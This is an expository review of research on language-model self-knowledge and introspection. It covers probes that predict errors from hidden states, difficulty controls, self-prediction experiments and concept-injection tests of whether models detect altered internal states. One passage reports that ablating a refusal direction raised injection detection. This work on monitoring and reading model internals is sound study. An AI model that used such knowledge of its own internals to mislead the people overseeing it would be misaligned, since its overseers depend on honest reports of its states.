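A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model. For example, anyone could guess from the questions alone that a given model can name the capital of France but not the horse that came third in a provincial race in 1911. A probe that tells such questions apart will have a good AUROC, but it may have learned only which questions are hard.

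Self-knowledge would require privileged access, which is information about a model's own processing that an observer could not get from the input or the output. Researchers test for this by predicting whether a model answers correctly, first from its own hidden states and then from those of another model that reads the same questions. This comparison gives evidence about the second link, the traces a process leaves inside the model. Other experiments begin to test the third link, what a model can report, by asking models to predict their own behaviour.

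### Training a model to predict its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. For each trivia question, they had the model give 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. If 20 were correct, the target was about 67%.

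On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions separated those it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. The predictions also changed with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the prediction to 78%.

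Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" To check, they took two models of the same design and roughly equal ability, A and B, which they had trained on different text. They looked only at trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

| Average predicted chance of success | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
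|---|---|---|
| Model A's prediction | 46% | 41% |
| Model B's prediction | 41% | 48% |

Each model gave higher chances to the questions it could answer itself, so its predictions contained some information specific to that model. But the differences were only five to seven percentage points.

They also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B learned to predict its own success better than model A learned to predict B's (AUROC 0.87 against 0.85). The two models learned to predict A's success equally well.

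### What the question alone gives away

Later researchers asked how much of a probe's success an observer could match by reading the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's hidden states at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. Like Hong and colleagues, they used a difference in means as the probe, in this case between the hidden states for questions the model got right and those for questions it got wrong.

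For comparison, they trained an outside predictor on embeddings of the questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes what a text means, and these came from a separate OpenAI model. They trained both methods on trivia and tested them on several kinds of question. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Test questions | Outside predictor | Probe on the model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
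| Trivia | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.53 |

On trivia, the outside predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, although it had no access to their hidden states. The probe worked better on most other kinds of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that it detects a signal of the model's own competence.

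That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The probe may transfer better because a language model's hidden states represent difficulty better than an embedding does, and another language model might represent it equally well. In some of the examples, the scores seem to reflect how famous the person is. When Mistral 7B gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late.

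Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, identify several surface patterns that a probe can exploit. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can do well by recognizing the subject. If some questions offer two options and others are open-ended, it can use the format, since guesses on two-option questions are right half the time. Incomplete answer keys create another pattern, because they mark correct answers as wrong more often on some topics than on others.

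To measure the combined effect, Seo and colleagues had a tiny text encoder with 22.7 million parameters read each question, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder knows very little about the world and nothing about LLaMA, but the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. They then subtracted this figure from the score of a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states. For ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions:

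all subjects in training and test: 0.8876 − 0.8261 = 0.0615
different subjects in training and test: 0.7034 − 0.5755 = 0.1279

Keeping the subjects separate lowered the probe's measured performance, but a larger share of its remaining success came from information the encoder could not supply. Not all of that information is self-knowledge. The encoder was chosen for its lack of knowledge, so it can't distinguish a famous painter from an obscure one, but any other large model could.

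Controls like these are still uncommon. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that most studies predicting the outcome of a model's reasoning from hidden states do not control for problem difficulty. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) shows how well outside predictors can judge correctness when trained on records of models' past answers.

### Comparing models where they disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used other language models of similar size as the outsiders. They treat a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

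hidden state ≈ public part ⊕ private part

The public part contains features of the question that any model reading it could represent, such as its subject. The private part contains states specific to one model, such as whether it recalled a fact. The symbol ⊕ means only that the hidden state combines the two. No formula separates them, so the researchers had to infer the private part by comparing probes.

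Their three main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target model, they trained a self-probe on its own hidden states and outside probes on the hidden states of the other models and of an embedding model. They trained every probe to predict from the question whether the target model would answer correctly. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K).

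On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Outside probes did about as well for all three models on mathematics and for two of the three on facts. Gemma's self-probe did better on facts, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private knowledge. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An example with ten questions shows why this matters. Suppose that an outside probe reads model B's hidden states and detects perfectly whether B will succeed, but picks up nothing about model A. The task is to predict A's results:

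| Questions | Model A | Model B | Self-probe predicts A correctly | Outside probe predicts A correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 to 8 | wrong | wrong | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 9 | right | wrong | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 10 | wrong | right | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The two probes have equal totals, but the outside probe did well only because B usually succeeds where A does. On questions 9 and 10, where the models disagree, only the self-probe predicts A's results, which suggests that A's hidden states offer an advantage the totals don't show.

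The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them on those that only one of the two models answered correctly. If they had trained on these questions alone, the outside probe could have learned to predict that A is right whenever B is wrong.

On this test, the self-probe did better than the outside probes for every model on every factual dataset, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The pattern was the same when the probes were small neural networks. On mathematics, self-probes had no advantage, and outside probes often did slightly better.

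### How large the advantage is

Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage on facts at about 5%. This is neither a gain of five percentage points in accuracy nor a gain of 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

share of the gap closed = (self-probe − best outside probe) / (1 − best outside probe)

The raw gains in AUROC are smaller. In a version of the experiment that adds the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible outsider, they range from 0.015 to 0.034 for the three main models on factual questions. The largest gain, for Gemma on TriviaQA, closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. That gap was therefore 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50, which puts the best outside probe at about 0.50 and Gemma's self-probe at about 0.53. At 0.53, the self-probe would rank a question Gemma answered correctly above one it didn't about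 53 times in 100.

The same calculation puts Gemma's self-probe at about 0.75 on all the TriviaQA questions, so most of its success disappeared on the questions where knowing how hard a question is in general doesn't help. These scores are averages over layers, including early ones that contribute little. At the best layer, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA rose to 0.081, but the self-probe still reached only about 0.56.

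On facts, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the last layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which early layers gather facts about a subject and later layers select one. On MATH, the advantage stayed near zero throughout, and on GSM1K the outside probes did better at most layers.

When Ashuach and colleagues predicted the success of Qwen-3-32B itself, its self-probe had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka. So the effect is not limited to the smallest models, though Qwen-3-32B is still small by current standards.

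### Is the test fair to the outside probe?

Questions on which two models differ tend to be borderline, unlike most of the questions the probes trained on. This difference, known as a distribution shift, might favour self-probes even if models have no private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes were hurt more.

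But the test also handicaps the outside probes, because it selects exactly the questions on which B's success is misleading about A. In the ten-question example, the outside probe gets both disagreements wrong, which is worse than guessing. Some of the self-probe's lead could come from this handicap instead of from anything in A's hidden states. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the published figures imply an average AUROC of about 0.48 for the best outside probe and 0.50 for the self-probe, so the self-probe was ahead without doing better than chance.

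Some private knowledge remains despite the handicap, because an outside probe that systematically favours the questions B can answer must be using some information specific to B. But with the handicap, the 5% doesn't measure how much private information lies in the model whose success the probe is predicting. A third model would make a fairer outsider, since its own success would not be consistently misleading on questions that only one of A and B answers correctly.

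The contrast between facts and mathematics also has more than one explanation. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that mathematical difficulty depends on the structure of a problem, which any model can detect, while recall depends on what each model has learned. However, they limited factual answers to 32 tokens and let the models use up to 2,048 to write out their reasoning in mathematics. A hidden state at the end of the question may contain little information about whether a long solution will be correct. The mathematical result is therefore not evidence about fast answers to mathematical questions.

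Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, distinguish a model's self-knowledge from the difficulty that models share, using newer models that answer questions about images. They asked 27 open models and six proprietary ones to predict their accuracy on various kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. The open models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its lowest accuracy for finding details in high-resolution images, but its actual accuracy there was 94%, among its highest.

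Kim and Moon then removed whatever the other models' accuracy could explain, and checked whether what remained of a model's predictions matched its particular strengths and weaknesses. The average correlation was 0.12 for the open models, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. When the models answered five questions of each kind, the probabilities they assigned to their answers had a higher correlation, 0.26. So these probabilities contained information about the models' weaknesses that was missing from their predictions.

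### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model could predict properties of its own responses, rather than their correctness. They gave the model a prompt and asked, for example, what the second character of its response would be or whether the response would be an even number. The model had to answer without writing out the response or any reasoning.

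They trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on examples of the first one's behaviour. If the examples contained everything needed for the predictions, the two should have done equally well on new tasks. The model predicting itself did better:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
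|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

General ability can't explain an advantage in both directions. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although it had received no new examples of self-prediction.

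Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation. Given the text "the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off its second letter, *u*. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a single pass through the layers cannot simulate a whole story. It might also help explain why Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage on mathematics problems with long solutions.

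The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to everyday reliability. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

Later results conflict. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter test because a model may predict itself well simply by resembling itself more than any other model does. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a model with nearly identical knowledge. They concluded that the models had no special insight into themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison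 of self-trained and cross-trained models with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the cross-trained models did as well as the self-trained ones.

By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe the features inside Llama-3.1-8B. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71–89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24–66% of its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting that model's behaviour than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

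### Beating an equally resourced outsider

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a correct self-report isn't enough for introspection, even if an internal state caused it. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

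One proposed definition counts a process as introspection only if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited computing power could reconstruct everything the model does.

To apply the idea, Song and colleagues had four models each write a sentence and judge whether their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither kind of judgment was better than guessing.

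Song and colleagues cite the results of *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access, but self-simulation probably wouldn't meet their criterion. A third party could run Llama on the original prompt and read the second character of its response, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict that character. Binder and colleagues themselves point out that one could just run the model.

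The criterion also limits what we can conclude from self-probes. A researcher who can read a model's hidden states is a third party, and a linear probe needs very little computation. Such a researcher can therefore get the private information that Ashuach and colleagues found, even though other models can't. Their experiment doesn't test whether the model itself can use that information to decide whether to answer or warn the user.

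An outside model can even predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself can from the same record. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a history of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in other cases. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an outside analyst and made predictions from the same histories, the correlation was 0.28.

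### When recall succeeds but answers the wrong question

Even if a model has strong private knowledge that its recall succeeded, that might not help it detect substitution. For example, when a model gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago", its hidden state may contain a sign, absent from other models, that it retrieved a city strongly linked to Obama. That sign would be accurate, but it would not show that Obama was born there. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations resemble correct answers, which suggests that this is a real danger.

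A further experiment by Ashuach and colleagues makes this more plausible. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list, and trained probes on the hidden states that this text produced. On the three factual datasets, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance. The probes could not have relied on the relation the question asked about, because the text left out phrases like "born in" and "worked in". Much of the correctness signal therefore seems to come from the model's familiarity with the things mentioned, which is equally high when the model answers the wrong question about them.

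The disagreement test could address substitution directly if researchers chose questions where one model gives an associated hallucination and the other gives the right answer, with each model wrong in some cases. If a self-probe still predicted which model was right, it would be detecting more than a strong association with the subject.

Self-simulation has the same limitation. A model that substitutes on the bat-and-ball problem could simulate its answer, "10 cents", and correctly predict that it will give an even number. It would need a separate check to discover that the answer should be 5 cents. Binder and colleagues note that the second character of an answer depends only on the answer, while whether the answer is correct also depends on the world.

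In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on fast answers to multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held back from training.

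On the scientific and medical questions, however, the estimate followed the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. Yax and colleagues define consistency by how concentrated the probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and largest when the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. With natural logarithms, *H* is about 0.168 and log 4 is about 1.386, so the consistency is about 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is correct. If it is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question, which is the probability it gives to the correct option, is 1%.

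A model that reliably substitutes an easier question will answer consistently but inaccurately. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on medical questions, strongly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with its actual accuracy. Training on examples of a particular substitution might therefore teach a model to expect errors on similar questions, but the model would probably remain confident about unfamiliar ones.

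## Can a model report on its internal states?

Ashuach and colleagues found information in a model's hidden states that other models lacked. A model can have such information without being able to put it into words, in which case a user who sees only text doesn't benefit from it. Experiments on self-reports therefore test the third link, what a model can report.

A model's fluent description of its own process is weak evidence of what that process was. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The last of the six steps it listed was reading the poem aloud several times. It had no way to do that and was probably imitating what human writers say about their work.

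Comșa and Shanahan propose that a self-report counts as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. An older Gemini model met this standard when it correctly inferred that its sampling temperature was low because its own replies were consistent and focused. The example fails the stricter test of Song and colleagues, which requires an advantage over outsiders, because anyone who read the replies could have drawn the same conclusion.

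### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that a test must meet before it can show introspection in a strong sense:

- **Privileged access:** the report must depend on more than the input reveals. A model that says it is unsure about an obscure horse race fails this condition, because anyone could have guessed that.
- **Second-order computation:** the report must come from processing that represents the model's own states as states, instead of merely using them. A model that calls a film review positive is using a hidden state about the review. To report "my answer was a guess" in the required sense, it would have to represent a fact about how it produced the answer.

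Accurate reports can't show that the second condition is met. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state exceed a threshold. If alterations always push the numbers up, the program will always be right, but nothing in it represents an alteration. Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers need experiments in which the two explanations predict different reports, and will eventually need evidence about the mechanism.

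They acknowledge that the researchers they criticize did not claim introspection in this strong sense. Users may not need it, since a simple alarm that went off for substituted answers but not skilled ones would be very useful. The mechanism still matters for predicting whether the alarm would work on unfamiliar questions, because an alarm that responds to a side effect of substitution will fail wherever that side effect is missing.

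### Did the answer come from memory or from the prompt?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran the existing test closest to provenance in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with prompts that contradicted facts stored in the models. One prompt contains a claim, attributed to an encyclopaedia, that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, followed by the question of who manufactured it. The stored answer is Nissan and the prompted answer is Fiat.

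To measure which answer dominated, the researchers collected hidden states while the model reasoned towards its reply. They inserted each one into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Nissan or Fiat:

dominance of an answer = (hidden states that produce its name) / (hidden states tested)

If 40 of 100 hidden states lead to text about Nissan, Nissan's dominance is 0.40. Dominance seems to capture something that affects the answer. When the researchers strengthened the losing answer's hidden state on factual questions, the model's scores shifted towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

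They then tested whether the models could report these values. They sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high, and showed each model 30 questions with their labels. The prompt called the labels a "brain activation" score but did not explain what they measured. Each model then had to label new questions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33, and the models reached 0.42 to 0.54 on factual questions. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Gemma reached 0.39 to 0.43 and Llama barely beat chance.

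Singh and colleagues repeated the factual test with linear probes that saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes received the numbers that represent these names before the first layer processes them, so they had no information about the conflict in the prompt:

| Dominance to predict | Model's own labels | Probe given the subject and the prompted answer | Probe given the stored and prompted answers |
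|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stored answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama, prompted answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, stored answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, prompted answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The probes matched or beat the models every time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detected how common the names are, since models recall facts about frequently mentioned things better and may hold on to them more firmly. The comparison was not quite even, because the probes could learn from up to 450 labelled questions and the models saw only 30. It therefore doesn't prove that the models relied on the names, but it shows that a score of about 0.5 on this test is possible without privileged access.

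Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also run a causal check. They injected a hidden state that represented the prompted answer, without changing the text, and Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high for 47% of questions, up from 17%. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating dominance from the names would also change its estimate if someone altered its representation of a name.

Another problem is that the model's labels and the dominance scores came from different runs. The scores came from earlier runs, in which the model reasoned before answering. In the reporting test, it read the question and gave a label without answering. It was therefore predicting what would happen in a different run and could not have been observing the process it described. Even a perfectly accurate report of this kind would not identify substitution, just as a perfect probe for recall would not.

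The labelling method comes from Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. Their models read sentences about moral and immoral acts and learned to predict labels based on a chosen direction in their own hidden states. The models did best when the direction separated moral from immoral acts, a difference also visible in the text. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

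That control is not decisive, because Ji-An and colleagues had found that models report a direction less well when it accounts for little of the variation in their hidden states, as may be true of a direction based on shuffled labels. Another control avoids this problem. For directions that account for much of the variation, probes given only the input did at least as well as the models when both had the same number of examples.

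### Injecting a concept into the hidden states

In labelling tests like these, the text may always give the label away. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this by changing a model's hidden states while leaving the text the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the hidden state for a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average hidden state for the same request about other words. The result is a direction that stands for bread.
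2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials.
3. On injection trials, add the direction to the model's hidden states at one layer.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The third step is a simple addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × concept direction

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, said it detected a thought, named the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition rules out cases where the model starts talking about bread and infers the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released Claude models falsely reported a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

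A "yes" from such a model is much stronger evidence than a "no". Suppose a researcher disturbs half of 100 runs, and the model detects 20% of the disturbances with no false alarms. It will answer "yes" 10 times, always correctly. The other 90 runs will include 40 disturbed ones, so after a "no" the chance of a disturbance is still 44%.

In some failures, the injected concept affected the model's words, but the model did not report an injection. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model talk about the concept without reporting anything odd, or produce garbled text.

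Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain its successes. The model did need to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. People don't usually warn a chatbot that its next answer may come from the wrong process.

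Lindsey defines introspective awareness functionally, by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is true.
- **Grounding:** if the state had been different, the description would have changed with it.
- **Internality:** the state's influence on the description does not pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words.

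The Gemini model does not meet the internality criterion because it judged its temperature from its earlier replies. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation, which is close to what Singh and colleagues call second-order computation.

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns where an answer came from. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the hidden states that preceded the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having said it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the concept of bread after the reply, did not have this effect.

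The model's judgment therefore depended partly on its earlier hidden states, which is evidence of access to provenance. However, the check compares the output the model was about to produce with the text that appeared. A model that gives a substituted answer to the bat-and-ball problem was about to produce "10 cents", so that answer would pass the check.

### Do models confuse injections with unusual prompts?

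In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials in which the experimenters altered its hidden states. A correct "yes" could therefore mean that the model had detected the alteration or only that it had detected something unusual. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone made the state unusual. For example, one prompt read "You are obsessed with X" and added that everything the model wanted to say related to X.

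Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But when the only options were injection or no injection, both also reported injections on many trials with the obsessive prompt. When they added prompt manipulation as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the three-option test.

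The errors with two options are understandable, because the obsessive prompt probably pushes the hidden states towards the concept and neither option describes that well. The failure with three options is more damaging because it suggests that these models respond to irregularity in general and can't identify its source.

Singh and colleagues caution that their test does not directly measure second-order computation. A model could represent the content of its states without representing their source, or identify the source by a simple signature. Detecting substitution, however, depends on identifying the source.

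Claude models did separate injected concepts from text in a more limited way. Lindsey injected a concept into a model while it read an unrelated sentence. The model could often name a word related to the concept or copy the sentence exactly, depending on which it was asked for. The injection had not overwritten the text, but the model did not have to judge whether a given thought came from the injection or the text.

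### How a model detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers the best evidence that detection involves more than a bias towards "yes". The researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and traced what happened next:

1. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to some kinds of disturbance. The researchers call them evidence carriers.
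2. The evidence carriers suppress features in later layers, called gates, which promote the answer "No" by default.
3. If the suppression is strong enough, the model reports an injection.

When the researchers reset the gates to their level on trials without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, even though the injected concept was still present. Copying the gates' levels from trials with an injection into trials without one raised the rate of reported injections to as much as 25%.

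Training after the initial stage seems to create this ability. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B still could not detect injections reliably after it was trained to imitate good responses. It first did so after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

Singh and colleagues say that a detector is more likely to represent abnormal processing if it works for many kinds of abnormality and if later computations use it, for example to express doubt. The Gemma circuit partly meets the first criterion, because different concepts activate different evidence carriers but suppress the same gates. But a circuit that adds up many weak signals and responds when the total is high enough could still be an elaborate version of the threshold program.

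*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that Gemma could detect far more injections than it usually reported. Removing the direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, although false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single vector and adding it at one layer improved detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. The paper also cites Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections and reached up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct identification on new concepts.

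Such training may create a new ability rather than reveal an existing one, so Singh and colleagues exclude specially trained models from their tests. Either kind of ability would suit a developer who wants a working alarm.

### Signals that don't reach the words

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anything had been injected. But the researchers also converted its hidden states into scores for words, much as Geva and colleagues had done, and found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

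The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts they had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, still far below the log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, that perfect identification would give if all nine were equally likely. Results like these support the conclusion of the review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) that models' ability to introspect depends heavily on context.

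*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) is the largest study of the gap between signals and reports. It includes over 78,000 measurements of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while the model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked it whether anything had changed. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run, so a model that always said "yes" would score no better than chance.

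The most precise results come from two of the models:

| Measurement | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's report that something changed (AUROC) | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Linear probe at the altered layer (accuracy) | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Linear probe a few layers later (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |

Across 11,216 pairs of runs from these two models, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007. A statistical test indicated that their advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points. The smaller experiment with all eight models had 508 usable pairs and also found no overall ability to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. In that experiment, Qwen never reported a change. Mistral reported one in 95% of the altered runs that gave a readable answer, but also in 90% of the unaltered ones.

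The probes had learned from 144 labelled examples, while the models had received none. Ferrara therefore fine-tuned Qwen (trained it further on a narrow task) with 400 altered and 400 unaltered examples. Qwen then correctly classified all 100 new altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. In that test the alteration replaced the hidden state at the first three tokens with a random direction, so the result shows that a model can learn to report one type of change, but not that the same training would cover the others.

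Before fine-tuning, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.62 when Ferrara had altered its computation and 0.86 otherwise. The confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). The interval was calculated as if the 190 reports were independent, but they came from only 24 questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. This AUROC was also the highest of eight such results. If the effect is real, it need not involve introspection, because a disturbed computation could lower the stated confidence directly. The pattern does resemble that of the students who gave the substituted answer to the bat-and-ball problem but felt less sure of it.

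Ferrara's results are compatible with Lindsey's. Ferrara tested much smaller models, and many of the alterations, such as multiplying a hidden state by a factor, had no meaning that a model could name. Opus 4.1 also did poorly with meaningless disturbances. When Lindsey injected random directions, it detected only 9 out of 100, even at a higher strength than the one that worked for concepts.

### Reports on decisions that nobody disturbed

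Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied self-reports without injecting anything. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which hotel to book. Each character had hidden preferences, expressed as weights on five attributes:

score of an option = sum of (weight × value of the attribute, rescaled from 0 to 1)

Suppose a character's weights are −80 for noise and +50 for room size, and the other three are 0. A hotel with a noise level of 0.25 and a size of 0.2 scores −20 + 10 = −10. One with a noise level of 0.5 and a size of 0.9 scores −40 + 45 = 5, so the character prefers the second hotel. The model received only the choices, and because the weights were random, it could not infer them from common sense.

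In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its reports with the weights implied by its choices. They had not trained it to give such reports:

| Stage of training | Correlation between choices and true weights | Correlation between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

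The model had largely learned to choose before it could describe its choices. Over the same period, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use this information only if it is there. Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, support this. Its reports were poor when the team trained all its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

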